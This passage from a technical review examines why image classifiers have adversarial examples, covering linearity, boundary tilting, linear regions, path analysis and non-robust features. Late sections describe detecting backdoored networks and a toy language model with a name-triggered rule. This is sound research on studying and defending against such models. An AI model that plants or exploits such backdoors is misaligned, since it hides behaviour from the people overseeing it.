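They also constructed a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear SVM learns to ignore the left half and weight all the pixels on the right equally. An attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey to reach the decision boundary, and a person would then also be unsure of the class. The classifier is linear and its input has 10,000 dimensions, so linearity and high dimension are not enough to produce adversarial examples. Akhtar and colleagues cite this result as showing that the linear explanation does not generalise.

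Another objection is that an explanation that treats adversarial examples in linear classifiers and deep networks as the same phenomenon has to account for why the changes look different. On MNIST, only changes that people can easily see fool a linear classifier, and Tanay and Griffin show that these resemble the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7. The changes that fool GoogLeNet on photographs are too faint to see, and their pattern resembles random static.

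### A boundary tilted towards the data

Tanay and Griffin's alternative starts from the fact that real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible images. A decision boundary has to separate the classes within that part, but the data don't constrain its direction outside it, so the boundary can tilt until it lies very close to every real image.

A two-dimensional example shows this. Let one class have x₁ near 1 and the other have x₁ near −1, and let x₂ be 0 in every image. Classifiers that use the scores x₁ and x₁ + 20x₂ then give the same answer for every image from this distribution. The Euclidean margin at (1, 0) is 1 for the first classifier and 1/√401, about 0.05, for the second. An attacker can fool the second classifier by slightly changing x₂, which never varies in the data, and no test on ordinary images would reveal the difference between the two classifiers.

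Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt as the angle between a classifier's weights and those of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class with the closer average. They prove that tilting a boundary along a direction in which the data don't vary changes no classifications, and that tilting it along a direction with little variation changes very few. In one of their examples, the data follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the classification of only 0.2% of the images. Whenever the data have such directions, any linear classifier can be tilted to produce another that performs almost equally well and has adversarial examples arbitrarily close to the original images.

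They argue that when training produces such a twin, it does so by overfitting. They replaced 5% of the images in the black-and-white task with pure noise, which no classifier can learn to label. With a suitable penalty on large weights, the SVM hardly tilted. Without the penalty, it fitted every noisy training image perfectly by tilting to 97% of a right angle. Its adversarial perturbations were then barely visible and looked like static, like GoogLeNet's, even though the classifier was linear. On 3s and 7s, weakening the penalty increased the tilt from about 5% to 92% of a right angle, and beyond a certain point the error rate on test images also rose.

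From this resemblance Tanay and Griffin guessed that adversarial examples in deep networks also come from overfitting, through some nonlinear counterpart of tilting. One of their own results counts against this. When they first rescaled the digits so that every direction had equal variance, the SVM's boundary was as tilted as it could be and adversarial changes shrank to a Euclidean norm of about 10⁻¹⁸, yet test error fell slightly, to 1.5%. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works in deep networks by removing the tilt. This would fit its observation that adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks stay closer to real images.

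### A reply on behalf of linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues state that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is enough to cause adversarial examples. The black-and-white task is a counterexample if this is meant to cover every task. They also make the weaker claim that a linear model "can have" adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions. The task does not contradict this, but we cannot use it to identify which classifiers are vulnerable. A stronger reply is that Tanay and Griffin's ratio stays constant only if, as they stipulate, the weights keep the same distribution, and that in real networks they do not.

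*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) starts from how engineers set a network's weights before training. They draw each weight at random with a variance of 1/d, where d is the number of inputs to the unit, to keep outputs at a steady size from layer to layer. A typical weight then has a size of about 1/√d, and the attacker's shift is ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d. The clean output stays about the same size as d increases, so the shift grows relative to it in proportion to √d. This corrects Goodfellow and colleagues' estimate that the shift grows in proportion to d. With ε = 0.1 and weights of exactly ±1/√d, the shift is 2.8 for 784 inputs and 20 for 40,000.

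In the enlarged digits, by contrast, each new pixel has nearly the same value as its neighbours. The evidence for the right answer therefore adds up across pixels, and the clean score grows as fast as the effect of the attack.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the √d growth for a wide class of ReLU networks, but only before training, when a network cannot yet classify anything. Their experiments showed that it persists after training, but fades as the penalty on large gradients is strengthened. Regularisation also reduced the tilt in the SVM experiments, so the two accounts agree on this point. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that continuing to train after the training loss had reached its minimum could improve accuracy on test images while severely damaging robustness. This is hard to reconcile with the view that adversarial examples are a symptom of overfitting, since overfitting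 should make test accuracy worse.

On some tasks, linearity itself makes a classifier vulnerable. Fawzi and colleagues describe images that each contain one line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in the first class and darker by a in the second. A linear classifier cannot detect the line's direction, but it can classify every image correctly by adding up the pixels to get the total brightness. Changing every pixel by a is then enough to reach the decision boundary, and they prove that no linear classifier with perfect accuracy has a larger average Euclidean margin. For 2 × 2-pixel images, they show that a quadratic classifier can detect the line's direction, so an attacker has to alter the line visibly.

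For a linear classifier, all these cases can be described by the Euclidean margin, which is |w·x|/‖w‖ when the constant b is zero. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the condition for small adversarial changes as a numerator much smaller than the denominator. High dimension makes this likely when w points in a random direction, because w·x is then typically about 1/√d of its largest possible value. Tilting has the same effect when w points mostly along directions in which the data hardly vary. The textbook also proves that if the classifier's weights are at a large angle to those of the true rule, adversarial examples exist even where the classifier's margin is larger than the true one, since moving along w changes the classifier's answer long before it changes the correct one.

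### Theorems on two-layer ReLU networks

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that ordinary training can leave a tilt of this kind in networks with a hidden layer. They study networks with d inputs and m hidden ReLU units, and assume that all the data lie in a flat subspace that leaves ℓ of the d dimensions unused and that training changes only the first layer of weights.

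The proofs rely on the fact that gradient descent changes a hidden unit's weights only by adding multiples of the training inputs. Those inputs have no component in the unused directions, so the weights there keep their random starting values. For example, if a corner pixel is black in every training image, training never changes the weights attached to it. Those weights never affect a score in testing, but they take effect as soon as an attacker brightens the pixel.

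Melamed and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the part of the score's gradient that points out of the data subspace has a norm of at least √(kℓ/2md), where k of the m hidden units are on and ℓ of the d input dimensions are unused. When half the units are on and half the dimensions are unused, this bound is about 0.35 for a network of any size. They also prove that a single direction outside the subspace can flip the network's answer at any point in the subspace, and only the step size depends on the input. If a fixed fraction of the dimensions is unused, and a fixed fraction of the units is on and pushes against the current answer, the step needed is at most of the same order as the score. For the training points closest to the boundary, the score grows no faster than a power of ln d, while the length of a typical input grows as √d, so in high dimensions the step is tiny relative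 to the input.

The second theorem requires the number of unused dimensions, ℓ, to be at least 32(m − 1) ln(m²d), where m is the number of hidden units and d is the number of inputs. With 784 inputs, this allows at most three hidden units. Melamed and colleagues regard the requirement as a limitation of their proof technique, and their experiments with three-layer networks showed a similar effect. Real data also lie only approximately in a flat subspace. In MNIST, 153 of the 784 directions hold 95% of the variance and the others hold the remaining 5%, so training affects some of the weights that the theorems treat as fixed.

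Even under these assumptions, the altered input may leave the clean input's linear region, because some units that support the right answer may switch off and some that oppose it may switch on. The proof allows for this by using only the opposing units that were already on, whose outputs are certain to increase.

These adversarial examples come from a tilt left over from initialisation, not from overfitting. A classifier needs some variation in the data to overfit, which is why the weights in the SVM experiments never tilted along completely flat directions. Here the tilt lies in those flat directions. Starting with smaller weights or penalising large ones reduces it, and Melamed and colleagues prove bounds for both remedies. In an experiment on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights made the network more robust to changes outside the data subspace but had almost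 no effect on its robustness to changes within it, so adversarial examples within the subspace must have another cause.

*Feature Averaging* (2024) describes one candidate in a study of two-layer ReLU networks trained on data that fall into separate clusters. It finds that gradient descent tends to combine many features into one average, which separates the classes but is easier to disturb than the individual features. Suppose one class has 25 clusters whose centres are at right angles to each other and have length 1. A unit whose weight vector is the sum of the 25 centres outputs 1 at each of them, but that vector has length 5, so a change of length 0.2 to the input can reduce the output to zero. A unit whose weight vector is a single centre also outputs 1 there, but reducing its output to zero takes a change of length 1. The study cites an earlier theorem for similar data, in which gradient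 descent produces a network that classifies clean inputs perfectly but can misclassify them after small changes, although a robust network exists.

Min and Vidal proved a more favourable result for clustered data. Networks with a modified ReLU find robust solutions under an idealised gradient descent that takes infinitely small steps. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied how long ordinary gradient descent takes to reach a robust solution, using a network with two ReLU units and a single input, trained on two examples at −1 and 1. Training moves the boundary towards 0, the most robust position, but the remaining distance shrinks only as 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps.

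The boundary's position is a fraction whose numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows only as ln t. Halving the distance therefore requires roughly squaring the number of steps, such as from a thousand to a million. High dimension plays no part, since the network has only one input. Smorodinsky and colleagues think larger networks are highly unlikely to converge faster, because the same slow dynamics could arise in some small part of them, but their proof covers only the two-unit case.

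## Whether adversarial inputs stay in the same linear region and on the same path

Goodfellow and colleagues described neural networks as "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation". For a ReLU network, the strictest reading of this is that a clean image and its adversarial version lie in the same linear region, so the same linear map classifies one correctly and the other incorrectly. Researchers can check this because the network's weights determine exactly where each region ends. They can also check whether the two images use the same path, but this takes more work and the definition of a path is less settled.

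### Splitting a line into exact pieces

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* presents ExactLine, a method that takes a ReLU network and two inputs and finds every point on the straight line between them where the network changes from one linear formula to another. Sampling points along the line is simpler but can miss a short segment. In a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur found a range of situations where the advice was "strong left" inside a wider range of "weak left", which ordinary sampling had missed.

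The method works through the network one layer at a time. Along a straight line, the sum that enters a first-layer unit changes at a constant rate, from a at the start to b at the end. If a and b have opposite signs, the unit switches on or off at the fraction a/(a − b) of the way along. These switching points, sorted in order, divide the line into pieces on which no first-layer unit switches. Within each piece, the layer's output also moves along a straight line, so the same calculation gives the second layer's switching points, and so on up to the output.

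In the two-unit network above, the sum entering h₂ falls from 0.6 at the clean input (1, 0.4) to −0.3 at the distant input (0.2, 0.5), so h₂ switches off two thirds of the way between them. The sum entering h₁ stays positive throughout. The line between these inputs therefore has two linear pieces, with the score rising from 0.2 to 0.93 on the first and falling to 0.7 on the second. No unit switches between the clean input and the altered input, so the score changes linearly along the whole line between them.

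In theory, the number of pieces can grow as fast as d to the power l for l layers of d ReLU units. In practice, most units never switch along a given line, and the calculation often takes seconds even for networks with more than 60,000 units. It took over an hour on large ImageNet networks because of their large pooling layers. The measurements on adversarial examples come from smaller networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

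### The line from a clean image to its FGSM version

Sotoudeh and Thakur took images that the network classified differently after an FGSM perturbation and drew a line from each clean image to its altered copy. They counted the pieces of the line on which the network is linear and divided by the line's length to get a density. They compared this with the density for a random change of equal size. If the clean and altered images were in the same linear region, the line would have exactly one piece.

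The lines crossed many regions. In one example, FGSM changed a picture's label from "bird" to "cat", and the line had 213 pieces per unit of distance. A random line from the same picture had 129 pieces per unit of distance, and the label at its end was still "bird".

The table gives the density of the FGSM line divided by the density of the random line. It includes two kinds of robust training. In PGD training, the network trains on images produced by projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small gradient steps while staying within the perturbation limit. DiffAI training computes guaranteed bounds on the network's outputs for all inputs near a training image and reduces the worst case those bounds allow.

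| Training | MNIST: median (middle half) | CIFAR-10: median (middle half) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.36 (0.99 to 1.76) | 1.78 (1.60 to 2.02) |
| DiffAI | 0.98 (0.92 to 1.38) | 1.67 (1.47 to 2.03) |
| PGD | 1.22 (0.97 to 1.51) | 1.84 (1.65 to 2.10) |

For the ordinary network on MNIST, about a quarter of the lines had no more linear pieces in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The difference between the two directions is larger and more consistent on CIFAR-10. Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that adversarial examples lie in unusually nonlinear directions, which is the opposite of what they think the linearity explanation predicts.

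The FGSM line may cross more boundaries simply because the attack moves the sums entering the units further, even if the network doesn't bend more sharply in that direction. A unit switches only if its sum crosses zero. The score's gradient is a combination of the weights of the units that are on, so a step along it tends to move those units' sums further than random noise does. With the shifts from the 784-pixel example above (3.92 for the attack and typically 0.14 for noise), a unit whose sum starts at 1 could easily switch under the attack but would almost never switch under noise.

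Sotoudeh and Thakur also tested a weaker version of the linearity claim. The two images might lie in different regions with nearly the same gradient, so a linear approximation would still work well. They compared the gradient at the clean image, which FGSM uses, with the gradient in every piece along the line, weighting each piece by its size. The average difference was more than 250%.

This is a large change, since two gradients of equal length can differ by at most 200% of that length, when they point in opposite directions. If the percentage refers to the length of the difference, the later gradients must be at least one and a half times as long as the first, on average. However, a few images with starting gradients close to zero could raise the average considerably, so the medians in the table better describe a typical image.

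### How a step computed from one linear map can still work

FGSM can change the answer without a constant gradient. If s is the score and δ is the step, the total change in the score is

s(x + δ) − s(x) = ∫₀¹ δ·∇s(x + tδ) dt

where t runs from 0 at the clean image to 1 at the altered one. In a ReLU network, this integral is a sum with one term for each piece of the line, namely the piece's share of the line times δ·∇s on that piece. Only the part of the gradient that points along δ contributes. With 784 inputs, the gradient has 783 other directions in which it can change without affecting the result.

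In the 784-pixel example, the gradient has a length of 1.4 and the attack lowers the score from 2 to −1.92. Suppose that just after the start of the line, the gradient gains an extra component of length 3.5 at right angles to the step. The new gradient differs from the starting one by 250% and points 68 degrees away from it, but the score still ends at −1.92.

The attack can also succeed when the slope varies somewhat along the step. If the slope keeps its full size on 80% of the line and reverses on the other 20%, the score changes by 60% of the predicted amount and ends at −0.35, which is still an error. If it reverses on 30% of the line, the score ends at 0.43 and the attack fails. FGSM therefore requires the gradient's component along the step to mostly keep its sign.

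The 250% figure combines changes along the step with changes at right angles to it, so it doesn't show how well this weaker condition holds. The attack's success isn't independent evidence that the condition holds, because Sotoudeh and Thakur studied only lines that ended in an error, and on those lines the sum must have had the right sign.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the number of pieces overstates how much the function varies. It used integrated gradients, a method that attributes a network's output to individual pixels by adding up the gradient along the line from a black image to the input image. In the largest of three CIFAR-10 networks, this line had about 14,000 pieces on average. Excluding a few images that needed more than 1,000 gradients, about 220 evenly spaced gradients were usually enough to get within 5% of the exact total. Neighbouring pieces must therefore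 often have similar gradients, or gradients whose differences average out.

### Nearly straight scores in ImageNet networks

An earlier study of larger networks found more linearity. *Foveation-Based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (Luo, Boix and colleagues, 2015) examined AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG, three image classifiers trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. It first tested whether each network behaved like one linear map everywhere. If so, a perturbation would change the score by the same amount whatever image it was added to, and feeding the network the perturbation alone would give that amount. But the score of the perturbation alone was unrelated to its effect on an image's score.

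Closer to the image, they found that the correct class's score changed almost linearly with the perturbation. They took the smallest perturbation they could find that caused a misclassification, doubled it, and drew a straight line between the score at the clean image and the score at the doubled perturbation. The actual score at the original perturbation was close to the line's midpoint. The gap between the two was orders of magnitude smaller than the error from assuming that the network is linear everywhere.

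This is compatible with the ExactLine results, because the two experiments measured different things and a score can change almost linearly across hundreds of small linear regions. Luo and colleagues fitted their line to scores at both ends, so they tested whether the score moves steadily in one direction. They did not test whether the gradient at the clean image predicts that movement, or whether the gradient stays constant in other directions. Their result therefore bears more directly on the condition FGSM needs, although they checked it on perturbations they already knew to be successful.

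Luo and colleagues also found that a perturbation's effect depends on its position. Keeping only the part inside a box drawn around the object reduced accuracy almost as much as the whole perturbation did. Accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher when they kept only the background part instead. Linearity everywhere would not explain why the networks are so much more sensitive around the object. Luo and colleagues propose that these networks respond linearly to small changes in places where they recognise an object, and may respond nonlinearly elsewhere.

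They connect this to the ReLU units. When an object has activated many units, a small perturbation changes their outputs in proportion to its size. A larger one switches some of them off, and its effect on the score grows more slowly. The score curves do level off, but they do not show which units switched.

Luo and colleagues used the same idea in a defence that applies the network to a crop of the image. If the response is linear, the crop's score is its clean score plus the effect of the cropped perturbation. ImageNet networks recognise objects at many positions and sizes, so cropping changes the clean score little. The perturbation was made for one exact alignment with the network's weights, so it loses much of its effect when cropping moves it. Cropping restored accuracy almost to its original level. It also helped against perturbations designed for a particular crop, because the defender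 could use a different one. The tests used the two attacks available at the time, FGSM and the optimiser of Szegedy and colleagues.

### Adversarial examples inside the clean image's region

The clean image's own linear region may contain misclassified inputs even when an attack lands in another region. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, describe the clean image's region with a list of inequalities, one for each hidden unit, that keep every unit in its current state. The network is linear within these limits, so their attack can find the closest misclassified input there exactly, if there is one. It searches the clean image's region first, then the regions around randomly chosen points nearby.

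They note that the first region "in some cases" already contains the closest adversarial example, so the strict claim is sometimes true of a trained network. But the best solution within a region typically lies on the region's edge. The inequalities then stop the search from moving closer to the clean image along the decision boundary, and a smaller perturbation may exist across the edge. A margin calculated from the local linear formula alone can therefore be wrong, because the nearest boundary point it gives may lie where the formula no longer applies.

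The DeepFool attack treats the network as linear at the current point, steps towards the nearest boundary of that linear map, and repeats from there. Croce and Hein compared it with an exact method on 50 MNIST digits and a network with 50 hidden units. DeepFool's perturbations were on average 12% longer than the shortest possible ones, and 61% longer in the worst case. In this small network, a sequence of linear maps was therefore a fairly good guide to the nearest error, even when no single map was a good guide.

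To look for shared regions another way, Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, count the units that could switch within a given Euclidean distance of an image. If there are C such units, the ball of that radius contains at most 2^C regions. When C is zero, the whole ball lies in the clean image's region, so the network applies the same linear map to the clean image and to any adversarial example inside the ball.

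Zhu and colleagues trained small networks to distinguish 0s from 4s, using MNIST digits shrunk to 6 × 6 pixels, and set the ball radius at 0.4. The number of images whose ball had only one region almost always grew during training, so region boundaries tended to move away from the data. Balls around training images still tended to contain more regions than balls around arbitrary points, according to these upper bounds. They did not look for adversarial examples within the balls, and a larger network has many more units that could switch. The result makes the strict claim more plausible for very small input perturbations in very small networks than for the networks that Sotoudeh and Thakur tested.

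### Linearity and robustness

A linear response does not by itself make a classifier vulnerable. The linear classifier in Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white task had no adversarial examples, and any linear score withstands small input changes if its slope is small enough relative to the score's size. Robust networks can be more linear than ordinary ones. Along the same FGSM lines on CIFAR-10, Sotoudeh and Thakur's ordinary network had a median of 3.4 times as many linear pieces as the DiffAI network, and nearly five times as many for the upper quarter of images. It had a median of 1.5 times as many as the PGD-trained network. On MNIST, however, the PGD-trained network had slightly more pieces than the ordinary one, so robust training does not always reduce the number. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether fewer pieces make a network robust, robustness leads to fewer pieces, or something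 else causes both.

Two other studies from 2019 directly trained networks to be more linear. Qin, Martens and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalised the largest gap between the actual loss near an image and the loss predicted from the gradient at that image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, in *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa*, penalised curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the input moves. Both methods made networks more robust.

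The loss at an altered image is the clean loss, plus the change predicted by the gradient, plus the error in that prediction. If training keeps both the gradient and the error small, it can control the loss everywhere within the perturbation limit. In a network whose loss is strongly curved, the gradient at the clean image is a poor predictor of the loss a short distance away.

Training on FGSM examples can go wrong for this reason. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues found in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) that some networks trained this way developed sharp curvature near the data. FGSM then no longer found damaging directions, but other attacks did. Suppose the score at a clean image is 1. Increasing one pixel value raises the score with a slope of 1 for the first 0.02, then lowers it with a slope of 20. Decreasing the pixel value lowers the score with a slope of 1. With a limit of 0.1,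 FGSM follows the local slope and decreases the value, which leaves the score at 0.9. Increasing the value by 0.1 would have given −0.58. The initial rise makes FGSM step in the wrong direction, and the steep drop after it leaves the network vulnerable to other attacks.

So local linearity is neither sufficient nor necessary for a network to be vulnerable. The linearity explanation is still partly right about ordinary networks, because their scores often change steadily enough along an FGSM step for one gradient to identify a damaging direction.

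### Paths through the network

An input moves to a different linear region whenever any unit switches, so two inputs may be in different regions only because a few unimportant units differ. Path extraction tries to discard these units and keep the ones that matter for the output.

Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, attached an adjustable gate to each channel of an image classifier. A channel is a group of units that apply the same weights at different places in the image. For each image, they searched for gate settings that closed as many channels as possible while preserving the network's own prediction. The channels left open were the image's path. The paths of adversarial images diverged from those of the clean images enough to help detect the adversarial ones.

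Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, traced a path backwards through the network from the predicted class. At each unit on the path, they kept the smallest set of inputs that accounted for a chosen fraction of its output. If a unit's output of 10 came from contributions of 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, a 50% threshold would keep only the first contribution, and an 80% threshold would keep the first two. Combining the paths of many training images from one class gave a typical path for that class. Adversarial images tended to match the typical path of their predicted class less well than clean images did.

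Some of this divergence is unavoidable, because both methods select the units that support the network's prediction. If the network labels a clean picture "cat" and an altered copy "dog", their paths have to separate near the output, even if the network processes the two pictures almost identically until then. The same problem arose in the two-unit network, where a path defined by changes in the answer only restated the answer.

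Comparing the altered cat with ordinary pictures of dogs avoids the problem, since the network predicts the same label for both. If the altered cat's path also differs from the dogs' paths, as Qiu and colleagues found, the network is not simply processing it as a normal dog. The size of the difference still depends on the threshold, and neither method shows that the units it discards have no combined effect.

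### Comparing inputs by changing the weights

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid choosing individual units. They make small random changes to a network's weights and record how its loss on each input responds. The more two inputs depend on the same weights in the same way, the more closely their losses should rise and fall together. Like the Alignment Research Center's proposal, this practical method starts with trusted inputs and flags new ones whose processing does not match.

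The random changes come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on ordinary data, pulls them back towards their trained values and adds random noise. For the image experiments, Keenan and colleagues ran 2,000 steps and discarded the first 250, which left a series of 1,750 losses for each input. Because the right label of a new input is unknown, they measured its loss against the label that the unmodified network predicts. They correlated its series with that of each trusted input.

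For small changes, the covariance of two losses is approximately

∇ℓ(z)ᵀ Σ ∇ℓ(z′)

where z and z′ are the two inputs, each gradient lists how the loss on one input depends on the weights, and the matrix Σ describes how the procedure varies the weights. These are gradients with respect to the weights, whereas FGSM uses the gradient with respect to the input. Two inputs can therefore share a linear region and still count as different here.

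Suppose, for example, that we vary only the two output weights of the two-unit network, 1 and −2, independently and by equal amounts. The losses at the clean and distant inputs, which lie in different regions, have a correlation of 0.92. The losses at the clean and altered inputs, which share a region, have a correlation of −0.998 because we measure them against opposite predicted labels. A fairer comparison for the altered input is an ordinary input with the same predicted label, such as (0.5, −0.5), where only h₂ is on and the score is −2. The losses at these two inputs have a correlation of 0.46. With the distant and the ordinary negative input as the trusted set, the method would give the clean input a high score and the altered input a low one, and could flag the altered input even though it is in the same linear region as the clean one.

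Keenan and colleagues use two versions of the method. One scores each input separately by its correlation with the trusted inputs. The other, which they use to detect adversarial examples, maps all the test inputs at once so that inputs with similar loss series lie close together. An input's anomaly score is its average distance from the ten nearest trusted inputs. Before making the map, they remove direct links between inputs with the same predicted class, because a change to that class's output constant affects all their losses and would make them look alike for that reason alone.

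The detection results are given as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image receives a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. On a ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.982 for PGD, 0.972 for AutoAttack (a combination of several strong attacks), 0.888 for Square (which changes patches of the image without using gradients) and 0.880 for FGSM. At 0.880, the clean image receives the higher score in about one in eight pairs.

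Keenan and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. It comes from one network, and the map can use similarities among the adversarial images, so a single adversarial image among clean ones might be harder to detect. Detection of this kind generally works less well when the attacker designs the input with the detector in mind.

In another experiment, they mapped clean images, PGD examples, images from a different dataset and images with a backdoor trigger, all processed by one backdoored network. The images clustered mainly by predicted class. Within each class, clean and adversarial images formed separate smaller clusters, so the predicted class did not explain all the differences between them.

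There is also some evidence that the method responds to more than the output. Keenan and colleagues applied it to a language model that judges sums as true or false by one of two rules. When the prompt names "Alice", the model follows ordinary arithmetic, and when it names "Bob", it adds one to the first digit of the correct total. With only Alice's examples as the trusted set, the method identified Bob's examples perfectly, although both sets had the same two possible outputs. But the prompts also contained different names, so this result does not fully separate a difference in the calculation from a difference in the input.

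The theory behind the method was developed for backdoors and applies less clearly to adversarial examples. Someone who plants a backdoor wants to preserve accuracy on ordinary inputs, so the backdoor should depend mostly on combinations of weights that ordinary inputs hardly use. Keenan and colleagues confirmed this in a network with about 12,500 weights, where 208 directions in weight space accounted for 90% of the squared gradient for clean images, compared with 1,605 for images with the trigger. An adversarial example doesn't change the weights, and if it exploits features that the network also needs for ordinary images, it should depend on many of the same weights. In that case, the theory gives no reason to expect the method to detect it.

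### The senses that the measurements support

An adversarial example by definition leaves the network's weights unchanged, but in deep networks where researchers have measured it, it usually falls in a different linear region from the original input. This difference is weak evidence of unusual processing, because random changes also cross many region boundaries, often without changing the answer, and the line from a black image to an ordinary photograph can cross thousands. If "the same mechanism" meant "the same linear region", the network would handle almost every new image, however normal, with a mechanism that engineers had not tested. That definition also doesn't apply exactly to networks with smooth units such as tanh, because they are not made of linear pieces.

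The evidence on paths and weight changes is harder to dismiss. It indicates that the network processes adversarial images differently from clean images with the same predicted class, so a cat altered to be classified as a dog is not processed exactly like a real dog. These differences are a matter of degree. The detectors' scores for clean and adversarial images overlap, and every detector depends on choices such as a path threshold or a trusted set.

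None of these measurements identifies which features caused the wrong answer. A faint pattern that usually indicates "dog" could appear in an altered picture of a cat without the other patterns that normally accompany it in pictures of dogs. The path and the loss series would then look unusual, even though the network responded to that pattern as it always does. Testing whether such patterns exist in ordinary data, and whether networks rely on them, requires a different kind of experiment.

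## The non-robust-features account

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the faint patterns that attackers add to images also help predict the labels of ordinary images. They argued that a network trained only for accuracy will use any predictive pattern, whether or not people can see it.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an input into a real number. A measure of how furry an image looks is a feature, and so is a weighted sum of pixels in a pattern no person would notice. They work with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and rescale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data.

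A feature f is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E is the average over the data. A feature is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label, on average, when an attacker changes each input in the worst way the perturbation limit allows:

E[min y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

The minimum is over all allowed changes δ. For a useful non-robust feature, the average is positive in the first formula and negative in the second, so an attacker can reverse the feature's link to the label. The same feature may be robust under a small perturbation limit and non-robust under a larger one.

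A classifier multiplies each of its features by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and takes the sign:

C(x) = sign(b + Σ w_f f(x))

In a deep network, the features are the units of the last hidden layer. Ordinary training rewards a feature only for correlating with the label, so it doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features. Adversarial training penalises the network for relying on features that an attacker can reverse.

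On this account, the network computes the same features for an adversarial example as for a clean image and gives them the same weights, but at least one feature now has a value typical of another class. The two images need not share a linear region, because a feature can be a nonlinear function whose units switch on and off as its value changes. "Same features, same weights" is trivially true when the features are the last hidden units, as the two-unit example showed. But the account also claims that the features an attacker changes predict the label on ordinary images.

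### A worked case with two features

Suppose an input has two independent, normally distributed features, and the two classes are equally common. Feature 1 has mean y and standard deviation 1. Feature 2 has mean 0.1·y and standard deviation 0.05, so it is small but reliable. The best weight for each feature is its positive-class mean divided by its variance, which is 1/1 = 1 for feature 1 and 0.1/0.0025 = 40 for feature 2.

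On positive inputs, the score averages 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5, with a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24. An attacker who shifts feature 2 by −0.2·y lowers this average by 8, to −3.

| Features used | Weights | Accuracy on clean inputs | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 only | 1 and 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Feature 2 only | 0 and 1 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Both | 1 and 40 | 98.7% | 9.0% |

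After rescaling, feature 1 has a usefulness of 0.71 and feature 2 has 0.89. If the attacker can shift either feature by up to 0.2, their worst-case usefulness is 0.57 and −0.89, so feature 2 is useful but non-robust. If the limit were 0.05, feature 2's worst-case usefulness would be 0.45, and it would count as robust.

Feature 2 of an altered positive input has a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, as in a clean negative input. The classifier still multiplies this feature by 40, and the same weight that made the classifier accurate on clean inputs produces the error.

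The classifier is also steeply tilted by Tanay and Griffin's measure. A nearest-centroid classifier would use weights of 1 and 0.1 and get 84.4% of clean inputs right. Turning its boundary by 83 degrees raises accuracy to 98.7%. In Tanay and Griffin's example with x₁ + 20x₂, the second input never varied and its weight had no effect on clean accuracy. Here the second input's weight of 40 improves accuracy on new inputs too, so the tilt isn't a result of overfitting.

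The example also shows how a detector could flag adversarial inputs even if the classifier treats them in the usual way. An altered positive input has a negative value for feature 2 but usually still has a positive value for feature 1, a combination that is rare in clean data. If one altered positive input and one clean negative input are chosen at random, feature 1 is higher in the altered input 92% of the time. A detector that used only feature 1 would therefore separate these two groups fairly well, even though the classifier mostly gives them the same answer.

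Feature 2 also has the wrong sign in 2.3% of clean inputs. *Natural Jammers* (2026) examines whether non-robust features can mislead ordinary networks on unaltered photographs.

### Removing non-robust features from the training images

Ilyas and colleagues could not edit the features of a photograph directly, so they used trained networks to build new training sets. For most of these experiments they used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and ResNet-50, a deeper version of ResNet-18.

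They first trained a network adversarially, using PGD with changes limited to a Euclidean norm of 0.5. This is equivalent to a root mean square change of about 0.009 across the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. For each training image, such as a dog, they then picked another training image at random, such as a truck. Over 1,000 steps of gradient descent, they changed the truck image's pixels so that this network's last hidden layer gave nearly the same values as it did for the dog. They labelled the result "dog" and added it to a new, "robustified" training set.

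The starting images are chosen at random, independently of the labels, so that whatever remains of the truck cannot help to predict "dog". Only the features that the robust network uses should still predict the label. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built a second, non-robust set in the same way from the last hidden layer of an ordinary network. Its images tend to look like the starting images, so a person would say that most of the labels are wrong.

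They trained new networks on each set in the ordinary way and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test images.

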